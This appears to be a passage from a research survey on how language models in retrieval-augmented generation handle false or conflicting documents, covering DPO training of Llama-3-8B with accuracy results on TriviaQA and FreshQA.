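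Knowledgeable-R1 did well on both scores, but the false documents used for training and testing came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned how falsehoods are written in that benchmark. *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) uses the same test scenarios and separates those where a model should use the document from those where it should resist it.

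Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on its own reasoning. When the model's answer was wrong, they gave it a true document and had it explain why the document was right. They then told it the document was wrong, so that it produced a bad argument for its own answer. When the model's answer was right, they gave it a false document, so the good argument supported the model's answer and the bad one supported the document. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the good arguments.

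The table shows accuracy, in percent, on TriviaQA and on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. Without any document, the model scored 69.7% on TriviaQA and 32.7% on FreshQA.

| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, true document | TriviaQA, false document | FreshQA, true document | FreshQA, false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.0 | 12.0 | 91.3 | 2.7 |
| Prompt to weigh both sources | 86.7 | 34.0 | 66.0 | 19.0 |
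| Same prompt, after training | 85.3 | 61.0 | 70.0 | 29.3 |

On TriviaQA, the new prompt accounts for 22 points of the gain with false documents, and the training accounts for another 27. The obedience explanation fits the first part but can't easily account for the second, because the untrained model had the same instructions and still followed many false documents. In one case, it correctly listed Richard J. Daley's 21 years as mayor of Chicago, then accepted a document's claim that he was mayor of Philadelphia. After training, it used the same facts to reject the document. A model may therefore accept a falsehood because it fails to infer from what it knows that the claim is false, a failure that none of the four explanations describes well.

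The training also helped with false documents written by people. On questions built from mistaken Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 71.6%, and it did not fall when the document was true.

On FreshQA, the trained model gained about 27 points over the ordinary prompt when given false documents but lost 21 when given true ones. Most of that loss came from the new prompt, and training recovered only 4 points of it. Corrections matter most for questions whose answers change, and on those questions the model mainly went from accepting false documents to rejecting true ones.

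*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found this pattern across existing methods. On a benchmark that changes only the context, each method did well with correct contexts or with incorrect ones, but not with both. False contexts also shifted the model's answer by the same amount whether or not the model had been right, so a method that only detects a conflict between the model and the context cannot determine which is right.
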